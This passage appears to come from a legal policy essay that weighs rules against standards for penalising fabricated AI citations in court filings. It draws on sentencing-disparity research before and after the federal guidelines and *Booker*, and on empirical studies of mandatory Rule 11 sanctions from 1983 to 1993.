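| Complex | A published schedule that treats invented cases, altered quotations and misdescribed rulings differently | A judge weighs the kind of error, the filer's training and the time available |

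Much of the advantage that standards seem to have in fitting individual cases comes from detail, and a published schedule of penalties can be detailed too. People who say that standards fit better are often comparing a complex standard with a simple rule. A standard also fits badly if a busy judge applies it crudely. Complex rules do have a disadvantage, because rule-makers must think of the distinctions before the cases arrive, and with AI they may have to revise them often.

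Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) offers three tests for choosing among wordings of a rule. A rule is transparent if its words have meanings that everyone concerned accepts, accessible if people can apply it without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results rulemakers want. A rule that covers too many or too few cases falls short on congruence.

Colin Diver illustrates the choice with the retirement of airline pilots. A rule that nobody may fly after turning 60 is clear, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. A rule against pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" seems to match the goal, but people will interpret it differently. A set of tables covering age, eyesight, blood pressure and flying hours might sort pilots well, but it is hard to use. Adding exceptions to the age rule makes it vague again,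 since someone has to define the "reasonably healthy" 61-year-old.

A court could forbid citing nonexistent cases, require reasonable care with AI, or publish a table of tools, tasks and the checks each one needs. Diver warns that a short standard such as reasonable care can look easier to follow than it is, because it may leave unstated as many questions as the table spells out. Adding a list of factors helps little if nobody knows how much weight each one carries, which is a weakness of Castel's reasons for the penalty in *Mata*.

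Diver also suggests that drafters could test a rule by asking a sample of people to apply it to hypothetical cases, though he thinks this method is expensive and imperfect. Agreement among the answers would measure the rule's transparency, agreement with the drafters' own answers would measure its congruence, and the time people took would measure its accessibility. A court could try this with local lawyers before issuing an order about AI, which would cost little compared with a year of disputes over what "AI-assisted" means.

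### Why penalties are usually vaguer than duties

Recent AI reforms tend to pair a precise duty with an open penalty, a pattern Diver also found in criminal law and civil regulation. One reason he gives is that penalties serve several purposes at once, including deterrence, compensation and retribution. Even for deterrence alone, the right amount depends on the chance of detection and on what the offender gained, so a fixed figure will be too low for some people and too high for others. He also argues that vagueness does less harm in penalties than in duties, because everyone regulated has to understand the duty, while only a small group of officials applies the penalty, and only to people who have already broken the rule.

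As an exception, Diver expects detailed penalty standards where many officials set penalties, because supervising them is costly, and where caseloads are large. The US agencies for workplace and mine safety had both features, and both had detailed penalty standards. In an earlier comparison of four agencies, he had found the most transparent standard at the mine safety agency, which had the largest caseload.

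Many judges and adjudicators set the penalties for misusing AI, and nobody supervises them closely. Most of them see only a few such cases, so a published scale of penalties would save each of them little time. A scale could also make different judges treat similar people alike, which is a better argument for having one.

### How people respond to each form

Economic accounts such as Kaplow's usually assume that people respond sensibly to the law. Korobkin asks what changes if they make predictable mistakes, such as those caused by self-serving bias. In experiments, people who read the same facts about a lawsuit thought the facts favoured the side they had been assigned. A lawyer who skims a chatbot's draft may sincerely believe that skimming was a reasonable inquiry. Economists had expected vague standards to make cautious people take excessive precautions, such as avoiding AI altogether.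 Self-serving bias has the opposite effect, and Korobkin does not claim to know which is stronger.

Judges can also be misled by hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was, and psychologists have found this bias hard to remove, even in well-trained people. A judge holding a list of invented cases may struggle to believe that any careful lawyer could have trusted the tool. Under a rule, the judge only has to check whether the cases exist. This is an odd argument for a strict rule, though, because such a rule deliberately punishes the careful but unlucky lawyer whom a biased judge would punish by mistake. The main difference is that the rule gives the lawyer advance warning. Korobkin thinks the bias does less harm if the standard refers to professional custom, so "check citations as competent lawyers do" may be safer than "be reasonable."

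Rules create a different problem, because people go as far as the rule allows. If a town bans noise above 100 decibels, a selfish neighbour will play music at 99. Korobkin argues that considerate neighbours may do so too, since they infer from the limit what the community accepts. A well-meaning lawyer could likewise conclude that running every citation through a checker is all the profession expects.

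Markus Brinsa's blog post *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that his filing contained invented quotations from real cases. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. Under a rule that only banned invented quotations, the corrected filing would have complied.

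### When courts do not know what checking costs

Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, give regulators a reason to wait before they set a requirement. In their model, a precaution benefits the public but costs some people much more than others, and each person's cost is known only to them. A regulator who writes a rule has to guess how many people have low costs. Under a standard, people act first and the regulator sees how many took the precaution. The regulator then sets one requirement for everybody, and anyone who guessed that requirement wrong pays to adjust.

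In one example, a precaution has a benefit of 0.5. It costs some people 0.1 and others 1, and adjusting costs 0.05. If the regulator thinks every possible share of low-cost people is equally likely, the best rule demands nothing and gains nothing, while the standard gains an average of 0.076 per person. If the regulator is more confident that the share is near one half, the standard's gain falls to 0.046. Waiting to decide, as a standard allows, is worth more when the regulator knows less. It stops being worthwhile if adjusting is expensive, because people then no longer reveal their costs by acting differently.

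Standards also invite strategic behaviour. A single large bank that expects a vague capital standard can deliberately hold too little capital, knowing that the regulator may not want to impose a costly change later. A rule prevents this because the regulator sets the requirement before the bank decides how much capital to hold. Small parties, such as the solo practices and small firms that dominate Pfefferkorn's cases, cannot do the same because none of them alone affects the final requirement. A dominant legal research company might have some influence if so many lawyers relied on its checking tool that judges hesitated to call it inadequate.

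The model fits sanctions imperfectly because it leaves out fines. Its adjustment cost is closer to that of a lawyer withdrawing a bad citation within Rule 11's grace period. Even so, it helps to separate citing a case that doesn't exist from misstating what a real case decided. A court learns nothing by waiting if a precaution is worth the effort for everyone, and confirming that a case exists seems to be such a precaution. The Free Law Project, for which Hicks writes, builds free tools that let anyone check AI's work against court records. Reading every cited case closely enough to confirm what it decided takes much longer, and the burden varies with the lawyer's experience and the client's budget, so courts still have something to learn about that precaution.

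### The best case for each side

Supporters of rules can argue that many of the people judges catch citing nonexistent cases have no lawyer and will never read the case law. A broad standard gives them almost no guidance, while a one-line rule tells them exactly what to check. Checking that a case exists takes little effort, and the harm from a fake citation is the same each time. An honest filing almost never needs to cite a nonexistent case, so a rule would forbid very little that anyone wants to do. Filers would also not have to argue, before a judge who already knows the citation was false, about how careful a reasonable person would have been.

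A defender of standards can reply that software can increasingly catch the easy cases. If tools stop inventing cases but keep misdescribing real ones, the rule will cover less and less of the problem, and lawyers who satisfy it may think they have done enough. Judges would still need the power to punish the lawyer who deleted the quotation marks.

The two arguments concern different errors, so a court need not choose between them. Kotowski and colleagues suggest that a hybrid may often work best, with a rule that removes the worst options and a standard that governs the rest. For court papers, that would mean a flat requirement that every cited authority exist, with "reasonable inquiry" still covering what the authorities say. Barksdale proposed something close to this. The theory gives weaker guidance on penalties, because the main argument for a published scale is that it would make penalties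 more even between judges, and whether it would do so depends on how judges behave.

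## Did sentencing guidelines make punishment more even?

US federal courts have tried a published scale of punishments for crime, a much larger problem than AI misuse. Before November 1987 a federal judge could choose almost any sentence within wide limits set by Congress, often anything from probation to 20 years in prison, and seldom had to explain the choice. Guidelines then confined judges to a narrow range in most cases. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, and judges regained much of their freedom. Researchers have compared sentences across these periods to see how much a sentence depended on the judge.

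### Fifty judges and the same twenty files

The most direct way to measure unwarranted disparity is to give many judges the same case. In 1974 the federal trial judges of New York, Connecticut and Vermont took part in such an exercise. Marvin Frankel, a Manhattan judge who called judges' sentencing powers "terrifying and intolerable," chaired the group that organized it. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reported the results for the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency.

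Fifty judges received five presentence reports a week for six weeks. Probation officers prepare these reports on a convicted person's crime and background. Twenty of the reports were real, with the names changed, and were chosen to represent the courts' ordinary work. In an extortion case, the judges' sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In a bank robbery, they ranged from five to 18 years.

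These ranges reflected widespread disagreement, not just a few eccentric judges. In each of the two cases, at least six judges imposed 15 years or more and at least six imposed five years or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. Even without the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case, they disagreed about prison in 12 cases. Long-serving judges differed about as much as new ones.

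Nearly all the judges were severe in some cases and mild in others, and Partridge and Eldridge found no pattern that explained it. A study that compares judges' averages can therefore miss disparities in sentencing. Suppose one judge gives a fraudster two years and a robber eight, while a colleague gives them five years each. Both judges average five years, but the fraudster would get three more years from the colleague.

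The obvious weakness of the method is that the sentences are hypothetical. Partridge and Eldridge accepted that the judges probably took less care than they would in court, and a few gave sentences that the law did not allow. But they doubted that carelessness explained much of the disagreement, because experienced judges sentencing familiar crimes disagreed nearly as widely as the whole group.

Parole is a more serious complication. A parole board then decided when most prisoners were released, and in the extortion case the earliest parole dates ranged from one year to six years and eight months, a much narrower range than the sentences. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) cites a later reanalysis that traced much of the apparent disagreement to judges' different guesses about how long the defendant would actually serve.

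Researchers still use the method. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, its doctoral student Uhl and Justin Pickett of the University at Albany found that judges' sentences varied widely even for identical cases.

### Judges who draw their cases by lot

Studying real sentences is harder because each judge hears different cases. Researchers can match cases on features such as the offence and the defendant's record, and count any remaining variation as disparity. The result then depends on which features they choose, a problem that also arises when AI cases are matched by the number of false citations. In 1991 the Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal guidelines, matched cases on the factors in its own guidelines and found less disparity than before the guidelines took effect. As Anderson and colleagues point out, this showed little more than that judges were following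 the guidelines.

Researchers don't need to match similar cases when courts assign them to judges at random. Many federal courthouses do this, and some clerks used to draw judges' names from a deck of cards. Over enough cases, each judge in a courthouse should get about the same mix of serious and minor crimes, so a lasting difference between judges' average sentences must come from the judges or from how other people respond to them.

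Anderson and colleagues applied this idea to 77,201 federal cases from 26 court offices between 1981 and 1993, leaving out offices where the mix of crimes suggested that assignment was not random. They estimated the expected gap between two judges in the same office,

$$D = \frac{E\,|\theta_1 - \theta_2|}{\bar{\theta}}$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the judges' average sentences and $\bar{\theta}$ is the average for the office. If one judge averages 33 months, the other 27 and the office 30, the gap between them is 20%.

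Calculating $D$ directly from the recorded averages would overstate it, because even two identical judges will draw somewhat different cases. To measure this effect, the researchers randomly reassigned the 1986–87 sentences among the judges in each office, which removed any real differences between judges. The simple calculation still gave a gap of about 24%, compared with 31% for the actual judges. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that accounts for chance differences in cases, which gave a gap of 17%.

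### What the 1987 guidelines changed

The guidelines are a grid of 258 boxes. One axis is the seriousness of the crime and the other is the defendant's criminal record, and each box gives a range of months in prison. The top of the range is about 25% above the bottom. When the guidelines were binding, a judge could go outside the range only if the case was unusual in a way the guidelines had not adequately considered, or if the prosecutor asked for a lower sentence to reward the defendant's cooperation.

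After the guidelines took effect, the expected gap between two judges fell from 17% of the sample's average sentence in 1986–87 (4.9 of 29 months) to 11% in 1988–93 (3.9 of 35 months). *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) also found an improvement, using a different measure. It estimated that the identity of the judge explained 2.32% of all variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% in 1994–95.

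A judge effect of 2% is compatible with a gap of 17%. Federal sentences range from nothing to decades, mostly because crimes differ. The judge can therefore explain little of the total variation and still add five months to a sentence, which a defendant has reason to care about.

The guidelines may not be the only reason that differences between judges fell. In 1986 Congress had also created long mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes, which limited judges in a similar way. The guidelines did not apply to about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989, because the crimes were older or because courts were still deciding whether the guidelines were constitutional. When Anderson and colleagues skipped 1988 and compared the same judges in 1986–87 and 1989–90, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance, although their estimates of the differences for other years after 1987 were lower.

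They also measured the sentence announced in court, not the time served. Before 1987 the parole board had its own grid, which may already have evened out some of the differences between judges. The new system abolished parole, so the improvement in time served could be smaller than in announced sentences.

### *Booker* and the return of discretion

Under the binding guidelines, a judge could raise a sentence based on facts that no jury had considered, such as the quantity of drugs involved. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial. To fix the problem, it made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate and consider the guideline range, but they can choose another sentence, and appeals courts review only whether the result is reasonable. Two decisions in 2007, *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, required appeals courts to defer more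 to trial judges and allowed judges to depart from the guidelines because they disagreed with the Commission's policy.

Ryan Scott published an early study of the effects in 2010. He examined 2,659 sentences by ten federal judges in Boston, according to *Discrepancies in Criminal Sentencing*, a post from Harvard's social science institute, IQSS. Yang's 2013 working paper, *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, summarizes his findings. The judge's effect on sentence length almost doubled. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the average gap between the court's harsher and more lenient judges grew to more than two years. Some judges went below the guideline range about as often as before, in around 16% of cases, while others did so in as many as 53%. Ten judges in one city are a small sample, though, and the Harvard post raises the question of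 whether the court assigned their cases at random.

Crystal Yang's nationwide study, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges and found that disparities between judges had doubled since *Booker*. In the working paper version, which used a larger sample of over 600,000, defendants assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average received an extra 2.6 months before *Booker* and an extra 5.3 months after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*.

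These figures can be roughly compared with the earlier ones. If judges' harshness follows a bell curve, the expected gap between two judges is about 1.13 times the standard deviation, so Yang's results imply gaps of about three months before *Booker* and six after 2007. Yang (2015), in *Free at Last?*, equates two months with 4% of the average sentence, which implies an average of around 50 months and a later gap of about 12%. The samples and methods differ, but 12% is closer to the 11% that Anderson and colleagues found under binding guidelines than to the 17% they found before them. Advisory guidelines may have preserved part of the reduction in the gap between judges.

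Yang also found that judges appointed after *Booker* were less attached to the guidelines than judges who had served when the guidelines were mandatory. If so, the guidelines shape judges' habits for years after the guidelines are no longer mandatory, and disparity should grow gradually as new judges arrive.

The official figures fit this account. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) covers 143,589 sentences by 413 judges in 30 cities. For each judge, the Commission calculated the average percentage by which sentences fell above or below the bottom of the guideline range, then compared it with the city's average. The gap between a city's harshest and most lenient judges averaged 18.2 percentage points from 2005 to 2007. It rose to 23.7 points between then and 2011, and to 27.6 points by 2017. For a defendant whose range starts at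 60 months, the gap is about 11 months in the earliest period and 17 in the latest.

One unusual judge can widen the distance between extremes, but the standard deviation, which depends on all the judges, also rose, from 5.8 to 8.3. The extremes moved further apart in 25 of the 30 cities, although a few became more uniform. A year later the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2020) reported that differences between districts had also grown after *Booker*.

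National averages hide how much the differences between judges vary from one courthouse to another. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, a report by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, compared judges' median sentences in 159 courthouses. In seven, every judge had the same median, and in another 30 the medians were within six months of each other. In five courthouses, they were more than 60 months apart.

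### Crimes that have no guideline

A few federal crimes have never had a sentencing guideline, so their cases show how judges sentence without one. *A World Without Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (Merchant, 2025) collects hundreds of these cases, including child abuse and repeated drunk driving on federal or tribal land. Judges are supposed to borrow the guideline for the most similar crime, or use their own judgment if no similar crime has one. But they disagree about when to borrow, so they have sentenced some people under a guideline and others without one for the same offence.

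Sentences varied much more without a guideline, even after Merchant adjusted for the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record. Some parents convicted of child endangerment received two years in prison and others 15. Two men received ten years each for a fourth and fifth drunk-driving offence that caused no accident. Other offenders received probation, and the median sentence was about a year. Judges without a guideline were also harsher in almost every category. This evidence is weaker than a lottery would provide, because the judges chose whether to borrow a guideline, and a judge who found a case unusually shocking may have been less willing to borrow one.

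Merchant mainly blames missing information. Craig Morrison, an Oklahoma man, received 25 years for abusing a three-year-old. His lawyer had found shorter sentences for similar crimes in the same appeals region, but the appeals court said only nationwide differences counted. The nationwide average was between 35 and 60 months, but nobody in the case knew this because the Commission had not published it.

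Guidance can help without being as rigid as the 1987 grid. *Judicial Discretion Lit Review*, a set of research notes from Washington state's Sentencing Guidelines Commission, summarizes a 2008 comparison of three states, which found that narrower ranges made sentences only slightly more predictable. Virginia's voluntary guidelines, which allow wide ranges, did not lead to measurable discrimination. In Michigan, where the ranges were very wide, different parts of the state applied the guidelines differently. England and Wales in effect use a presumptive range, which applies unless the judge gives reasons to depart from it. Courts there must follow the guidelines unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice.

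The federal system has become even looser. *The New Lawlessness in Sentencing* (Meixner, 2026) describes a 2025 amendment that deleted all of the Commission's guidance on defendants' backgrounds, such as a traumatic childhood or untreated mental illness. The guidelines had discouraged judges from considering these factors in most cases. Judges can now give them as much weight as they like, with no guidance on how much is appropriate.

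### The prosecutor's share

If guidelines tie the sentence closely to the charge, prosecutors have more influence over the sentence because they choose the charge, and they don't give reasons for that choice in open court. A 1979 Federal Judicial Center study described this risk before Congress created the guidelines. In *Booker Rules*, Baron-Evans and Stith (2012) cite the study in arguing against a return to binding guidelines. They think the advisory system is "actually working properly for the first time." Federal trial judges seem to agree. In a 2010 survey, 75% said advisory guidelines best served the purposes of sentencing, while 3% preferred the old binding ones and 8% preferred none.

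Kate Stith was also one of the researchers who found that binding guidelines had narrowed the gap between judges. She and her colleagues had already cautioned in 1999 that the guidelines might have widened gaps elsewhere. One of their examples was the reduction for cooperation, which a judge could grant only if the prosecutor asked. In 1994 defendants received it in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in the federal district that includes Philadelphia. In drug cases, an undercover agent could add years to the sentence by asking to buy a larger amount. The fall from 17% to 11% therefore covers only the judges' part of the disparity, and the researchers did not measure the rest.

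Yang found that prosecutors did not seek mandatory minimums uniformly in eligible cases and seemed to vary their use depending on the judge, possibly by replacing the original charges after the court had assigned the case. If so, some of the differences between judges measured through random assignment come from prosecutors' reactions to them. The Sentencing Commission's 30-city study could not detect this because it left out cases where a mandatory minimum equalled or exceeded the bottom of the guideline range.

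The dispute over race depends partly on the same point. Suppose police catch two men with the same amount of drugs, and prosecutors charge one with a crime that carries ten years and the other with a crime that carries five. If the judge gives each man the lowest sentence available, a study that compares sentences with guideline ranges will find no disparity. Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, argue that most earlier research had this flaw. Their data follow cases from arrest to sentence, as the American Judges Association's *The Effects of United States v. Booker* (2013) describes. They found that Black defendants received sentences about 10% longer than similar white defendants, and that prosecutors' initial charges, especially those with mandatory minimums, could explain between half and all of the difference. They found no evidence that *Booker* had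 widened that difference.

Yang's 2015 paper reached the opposite conclusion about *Booker*. After the decision, Black defendants received two more months in prison than white defendants, and the gap was larger among judges appointed after it. The studies' designs may explain some of the disagreement. Starr and Rehavi looked for a sudden change around the date of the decision, since judges began departing from the guidelines at once. That method would miss a gradual change as new judges replaced old ones. But they also report that the gap was, if anything, slightly smaller at the end of 2009 than just before *Booker*, so a gradual change can't explain all of the disagreement.

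Judges' politics seem to affect sentences too. Cohen and Yang (2018), in *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions*, used the random assignment of more than 500,000 defendants. They found that Black defendants' sentences, relative to those of similar non-Black defendants, were three months longer under judges appointed by Republican presidents than under judges appointed by Democrats. This suggests that some judges use their discretion in ways that widen the racial gap, but it does not show that binding guidelines would close it. The Washington notes quote research by Fischman and Schanzenbach, who found that racial gaps were generally smaller when judges had more freedom, and who blamed mandatory minimums for the later increase.

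The evidence on how judges differ is firmer than the evidence on race. Studies with different samples and measures agree that differences between judges shrank in the first years of the guidelines and grew after 2005. Researchers with large datasets still disagree about how *Booker* affected the racial gap in sentences, though Starr and Rehavi, like Yang, think prosecutors' charges contribute to it.

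### Applying these methods to AI misuse

Federal courts also generally assign civil cases by lot, so a researcher could in principle compare how two judges in the same courthouse punish fabricated citations, but there are too few cases. Anderson and colleagues required at least 30 cases per judge in each two-year period, and the Sentencing Commission required 50 sentences. Even if the 587 US entries for lawyers in Charlotin's database were divided into groups of 30, they would cover only 19 judges. They are spread across many state and federal courts, and a typical judge on the list probably has one or two. With so few cases per judge, chance differences between the cases would hide any real difference between judges.

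Giving judges identical files would work much better. Judges in the 1974 study returned 1,442 responses in about six weeks, nearly as many as the US entries Vaquill counted in Charlotin's database. Researchers have tried a similar test with Rule 11. A file on AI misuse could contain the brief, a list of its false citations, the lawyer's explanation and any disciplinary record. Judges decide many sanctions largely on paper, so the exercise would be more realistic than sentencing a hypothetical robber, although it could not show how a lawyer behaves under questioning at a hearing.

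The 1974 study's method could also be used to test which factors matter. For the last ten files, half the judges received one version and half received another, with a single feature changed, such as whether the defendant had pleaded guilty or gone to trial. A similar study of AI misuse could have the lawyer confess at once in one version and after two months in the other. That would show how much candour affects the penalty without relying on judges' accounts of how the lawyers behaved.

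Researchers can compare prison sentences in months, and the guideline range gives them a baseline for each case. Penalties for AI misuse have no common unit or baseline. If a court published a scale, even one that judges were free to ignore, researchers could measure how far each judge departed from it. Merchant's explanation of disparity also suggests that an easier step would be to give judges reliable figures on what other judges have done in similar cases. Charlotin's database already provides some of this information.

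A scale for fabricated citations could be much simpler than the federal grid. The guidelines have to rank crimes as different as bank robbery and tax fraud, while a court only has to establish whether a cited case exists and weigh a few factors such as repetition and candour. Mistakes in the scale would also usually do less harm. Fining a careful lawyer $1,000 too much is unfair, but adding two undeserved years to a prison term is far worse, so the objection that fixed penalties are too uniform is weaker here. It becomes stronger if the scale includes suspension from practice, which can end a small firm.

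AI cases usually have no prosecutor, but whoever notices the misuse and decides whether to report it has the discretion that prosecutors hold in criminal cases. In *Mata* and in the Alabama prison case, the opposing lawyers found the false citations. A lawyer who finds one can tell the judge, serve a motion that gives the other side 21 days to correct it, or just call them. Judges and their clerks choose how many citations to look up, and arXiv's moderators choose which papers to examine closely.

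A fixed penalty would give more power to whoever checks the citations. If a report always led to a $5,000 fine and a referral to the bar, an opponent could threaten to report a lawyer to win concessions in a settlement. A moderator who thought a one-year ban too harsh for a graduate student might quietly reject the paper on other grounds. The published penalties would then look even, but the real outcome would depend on who had checked the citations. To measure this, a researcher would have to check a random sample of filings or papers for invented references and count how many of the offenders had been reported.

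## What happened when court sanctions were made mandatory?

From 1983 to 1993, Rule 11 required US federal courts to sanction careless filings. Courts now use the same rule against invented citations. Sanctions were optional and rare before 1983, and they have been optional again since 1993.

### From three sanctions to 379

Under the original Rule 11 of 1938, a lawyer's signature certified that there was "good ground to support" the paper. A judge could strike a paper that broke the rule, but could discipline the lawyer only for a wilful violation. Judges hardly ever did so. *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation* (Kritzer and Zemans, 1993) cites a count of reported cases from 1938 to 1976, in which someone asked for sanctions in 19 cases and judges imposed them in three.

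In *An Empirical Study of Rule 11 Sanctions*, a report for the Federal Judicial Center, the psychologist Saul Kassin (1985) gave several reasons why judges seldom punished lawyers under Rule 11 before sanctions became mandatory. Judges disagreed about how much a lawyer had to check. Some punished only papers that were plainly a sham, while others expected the lawyer to find a reasonable basis for each claim. Proving wilfulness meant working out what the lawyer had been thinking, and striking the paper made the client suffer for the lawyer's fault. Kassin also suspected that judges disliked punishing lawyers, since they seldom used a statute dating from 1813 that let them charge lawyers for needlessly prolonging a case.

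The 1983 amendment addressed both the vague test and judges' reluctance to impose sanctions. It required a "reasonable inquiry," so an honest lawyer who had not checked could no longer plead good faith. It also used the word "shall" to make sanctions mandatory, where judges had previously had a choice. Between 1983 and 1989, trial judges imposed sanctions in 379 reported cases.

Both counts are much too low, because many sanctions never appear in a published opinion. Five federal districts published 66 opinions on Rule 11 from 1983 to 1989, yet their court files from a shorter period contain almost a thousand cases where someone invoked the rule. But publishing habits probably can't explain a rise from three to 379. The amendment clearly made judges punish more. Kritzer and Zemans point out that nobody had checked beforehand whether frivolous filings were common enough to need a remedy.

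### Ten disputes and 292 judges

Kassin tested whether judges were applying the new rule in the same way. He summarized ten real disputes and sent one summary at random to each of 474 federal trial judges. Each summary was two to four pages long and ended with a request for sanctions. He received 292 replies, with about 20 to 36 judges ruling on each dispute. The judges said whether the disputed paper broke Rule 11, whether the violation was wilful, and whether they would make the offender pay the opponent's legal fees. They also estimated how many colleagues in their district would award fees.

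In one dispute, a deputy sheriff had admitted facts underlying charges of fraud and extortion, lost his job, and sued because he had not received a hearing. Of the 32 judges who read it, 12 found a wilful violation, nine found a violation that was not wilful, and 11 found no violation. In five of the ten disputes, Kassin could not statistically distinguish the judges' answers from an even split among these three options. The table gives the results for half of the disputes.

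| Dispute | Judges who saw a violation | Judges who would award fees | Average share of colleagues expected to award fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trademark claim | 97% | 86% | 69% |
| Husband's challenge to a divorce court's order | 76% | 61% | 54% |
| Dismissed deputy sheriff | 66% | 58% | 49% |
| Hotel employees' discrimination claim | 59% | 44% | 37% |
| Magazine sellers' racketeering claim | 21% | 11% | 14% |

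Across all ten disputes, these results imply that two randomly chosen judges ruling on the same file would disagree about fees roughly 40% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed coins. The figure probably overstates disagreement in ordinary cases, since Kassin took the disputes from published opinions, in which judges had awarded fees six times and refused four times. Judges would presumably agree more often about a brief citing six cases that don't exist.

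Many judges also ignored the rule's requirement to sanction violations. Of the 76 who saw a violation that was not wilful and answered the question about fees, 30 would not have awarded fees. Four of those 30 proposed another sanction, and the other 26, about a third of the 76, would have imposed none. A few judges imposed no sanction even for violations they considered wilful.

Kassin found no significant differences by region or years on the bench, but judges who had imposed Rule 11 sanctions at least twice in the past year awarded fees in 58% of the hypothetical disputes, compared with 41% for the others. The first group was more likely to think that there had been a violation, but the two groups did not penalize the same perceived fault differently. Judges who mainly wanted sanctions to compensate the opponent awarded fees 61% of the time, compared with 35% for those who mainly wanted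 to punish.

Judges were poor at predicting their colleagues' decisions. Their estimates of how many would award fees ranged from 0 to 96% and averaged 38%, while 48% actually did. The comparison isn't exact, because judges were guessing about their own district and Kassin compared the guesses with a national sample.

Judges who would have awarded fees expected 63% of their colleagues to do the same, while those who would have refused expected only 14% to award them. Kassin attributes this gap to the common tendency to assume that others share one's views. But part of it arose because judges read different disputes, and those who read about a clear violation would naturally award fees and expect others to do so. Kassin's totals for each dispute suggest that perfectly informed judges would have answered about 59% and 38% respectively, so the judges who would have refused fees misjudged their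 colleagues more. If judges knew this little about one another, lawyers could hardly have known what to expect.

Kassin also gave some judges a version of a frivolous tax case in which the taxpayers had no lawyer. These judges were just as likely to see a violation, but only 7% saw bad faith, compared with 33% of those told that a lawyer had filed the claim. They also leaned towards smaller fee awards, though with only 36 judges that difference could be due to chance.

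Kassin's survey took place within two years of the amendment, when some judges may still have been used to the old rule. He also had no comparable results from before 1983, so judges may have disagreed more then.

### The 1991 study

By 1990, complaints about the amended rule had led the committee that drafts the federal civil rules to ask for evidence. The Federal Judicial Center's *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991) reports a survey of judges and a study of 55,328 case files from Arizona, Washington, D.C., northern Georgia, eastern Michigan and western Texas. Lawyers or judges had raised Rule 11 in 980 of those cases.

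Judges within the same district still differed. In Arizona, one judge imposed sanctions in none of the Rule 11 rulings, another in 11% and a third in 57%. The rate of sanctions differed significantly between judges in three of the five districts. These gaps are a less reliable measure of unwarranted disparity than those in the sentencing studies. Even if the courts assigned cases at random, lawyers knew who their judge was when they decided whether to request sanctions, and they may have brought weaker requests to judges with a reputation for granting them.

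The researchers also found signs of consistency. In the five districts, judges rarely reversed themselves when asked to reconsider, and appeals courts overturned only four orders imposing sanctions. In published appeals, however, courts reversed 69 of the 177 sanctions whose imposition they either upheld or overturned. Courts may be more likely to publish reversals, so the true rate was probably lower. But even a low rate is weak evidence that two judges would have reached the same decision. In 1990 the Supreme Court told appeals courts to overturn Rule 11 rulings only for an abuse of discretion, and under that test an appeals court can uphold both a judge who punishes and one who does not.

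The study's only evidence on deterrence is the judges' impressions. About 41% said groundless litigation had become less of a problem in their district since 1983, and 43% said it had stayed the same. They rated several ordinary tools above Rule 11. For example, about 51% called prompt rulings on motions to dismiss very effective against groundless cases, while 23% said the same of Rule 11 sanctions. This ranking is plausible, because quickly dismissing a bad claim removes most of the reason for filing it.

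Plaintiffs or their lawyers received between 61% and 81% of the sanctions in each district, only partly because their opponents requested sanctions more often. Of the requests that Arizona judges decided, they granted 35% of those targeting plaintiffs and 5% of those targeting defendants. A plaintiff has to allege facts at the start, often before seeing the other side's documents, whereas a defendant can begin by denying them. The 1983 rule may therefore have been harder for plaintiffs to follow, even if judges applied it without bias.

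### Side disputes and claims that nobody filed

Critics complained that arguments over sanctions had become lawsuits within lawsuits. The Federal Judicial Center estimated that the rule came up in only 2% to 3% of cases, but many of those disputes seem to have been pointless. When judges ruled on sanctions, they granted them 20% to 31% of the time, and they left many other requests undecided even after the underlying issue was settled. Almost all the judges said that at least some requests for sanctions were groundless, and 31% said that many or most were. Half said that a request usually made opposing lawyers more quarrelsome.

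A more serious complaint was that fear of sanctions was discouraging good claims, particularly in civil rights, where lawyers often ask courts to extend the law. Parties raised Rule 11 more often in civil rights cases than in contract cases. But judges imposed sanctions on represented civil rights plaintiffs and their lawyers in 7% to 26% of rulings, depending on the district, compared with 22% to 33% for everyone else. One of the researchers, Thomas Willging, read the file of every civil rights case that had led to sanctions in the five districts. He concluded that none of the lawyers had been punished for a good-faith argument to change the law. They had typically ignored the precedents against them or not known about them.

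Court files don't record claims that lawyers decided not to bring. Kritzer and Zemans surveyed lawyers in 11 federal districts in 1991 and analysed 2,421 replies. In the previous year, 7.7% had worked on a case in which a judge imposed Rule 11 sanctions. But 29.7% had changed how they prepared a case because of the rule, without anyone mentioning it to them. These changes included extra research, which the drafters wanted, but also dropping claims or choosing a state court.

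More worryingly, 18.3% had turned a client away, urged a settlement or advised against a lawsuit that they thought had some merit, mainly because of Rule 11. The figure doesn't measure how strong those cases were, and the rule's drafters might have been glad to see some of them discouraged. But lawyers' caution did not closely follow their risk of sanctions. Lawyers in northern Mississippi were the most likely to report this caution, at 29.2%, although their experience of sanctions was exactly average.

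Federal trial judges strongly supported the 1983 text. In the Center's survey, 81% said its overall effect was positive, 72% said its benefits outweighed the time it took, and 80% wanted to keep it as it was. Only 5% thought it had impeded the development of the law. These judges had seen papers that lawyers had probably checked more carefully because of the rule, but they had little way of knowing about clients whom lawyers had turned away.

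### Why the compulsory penalty was still unpredictable

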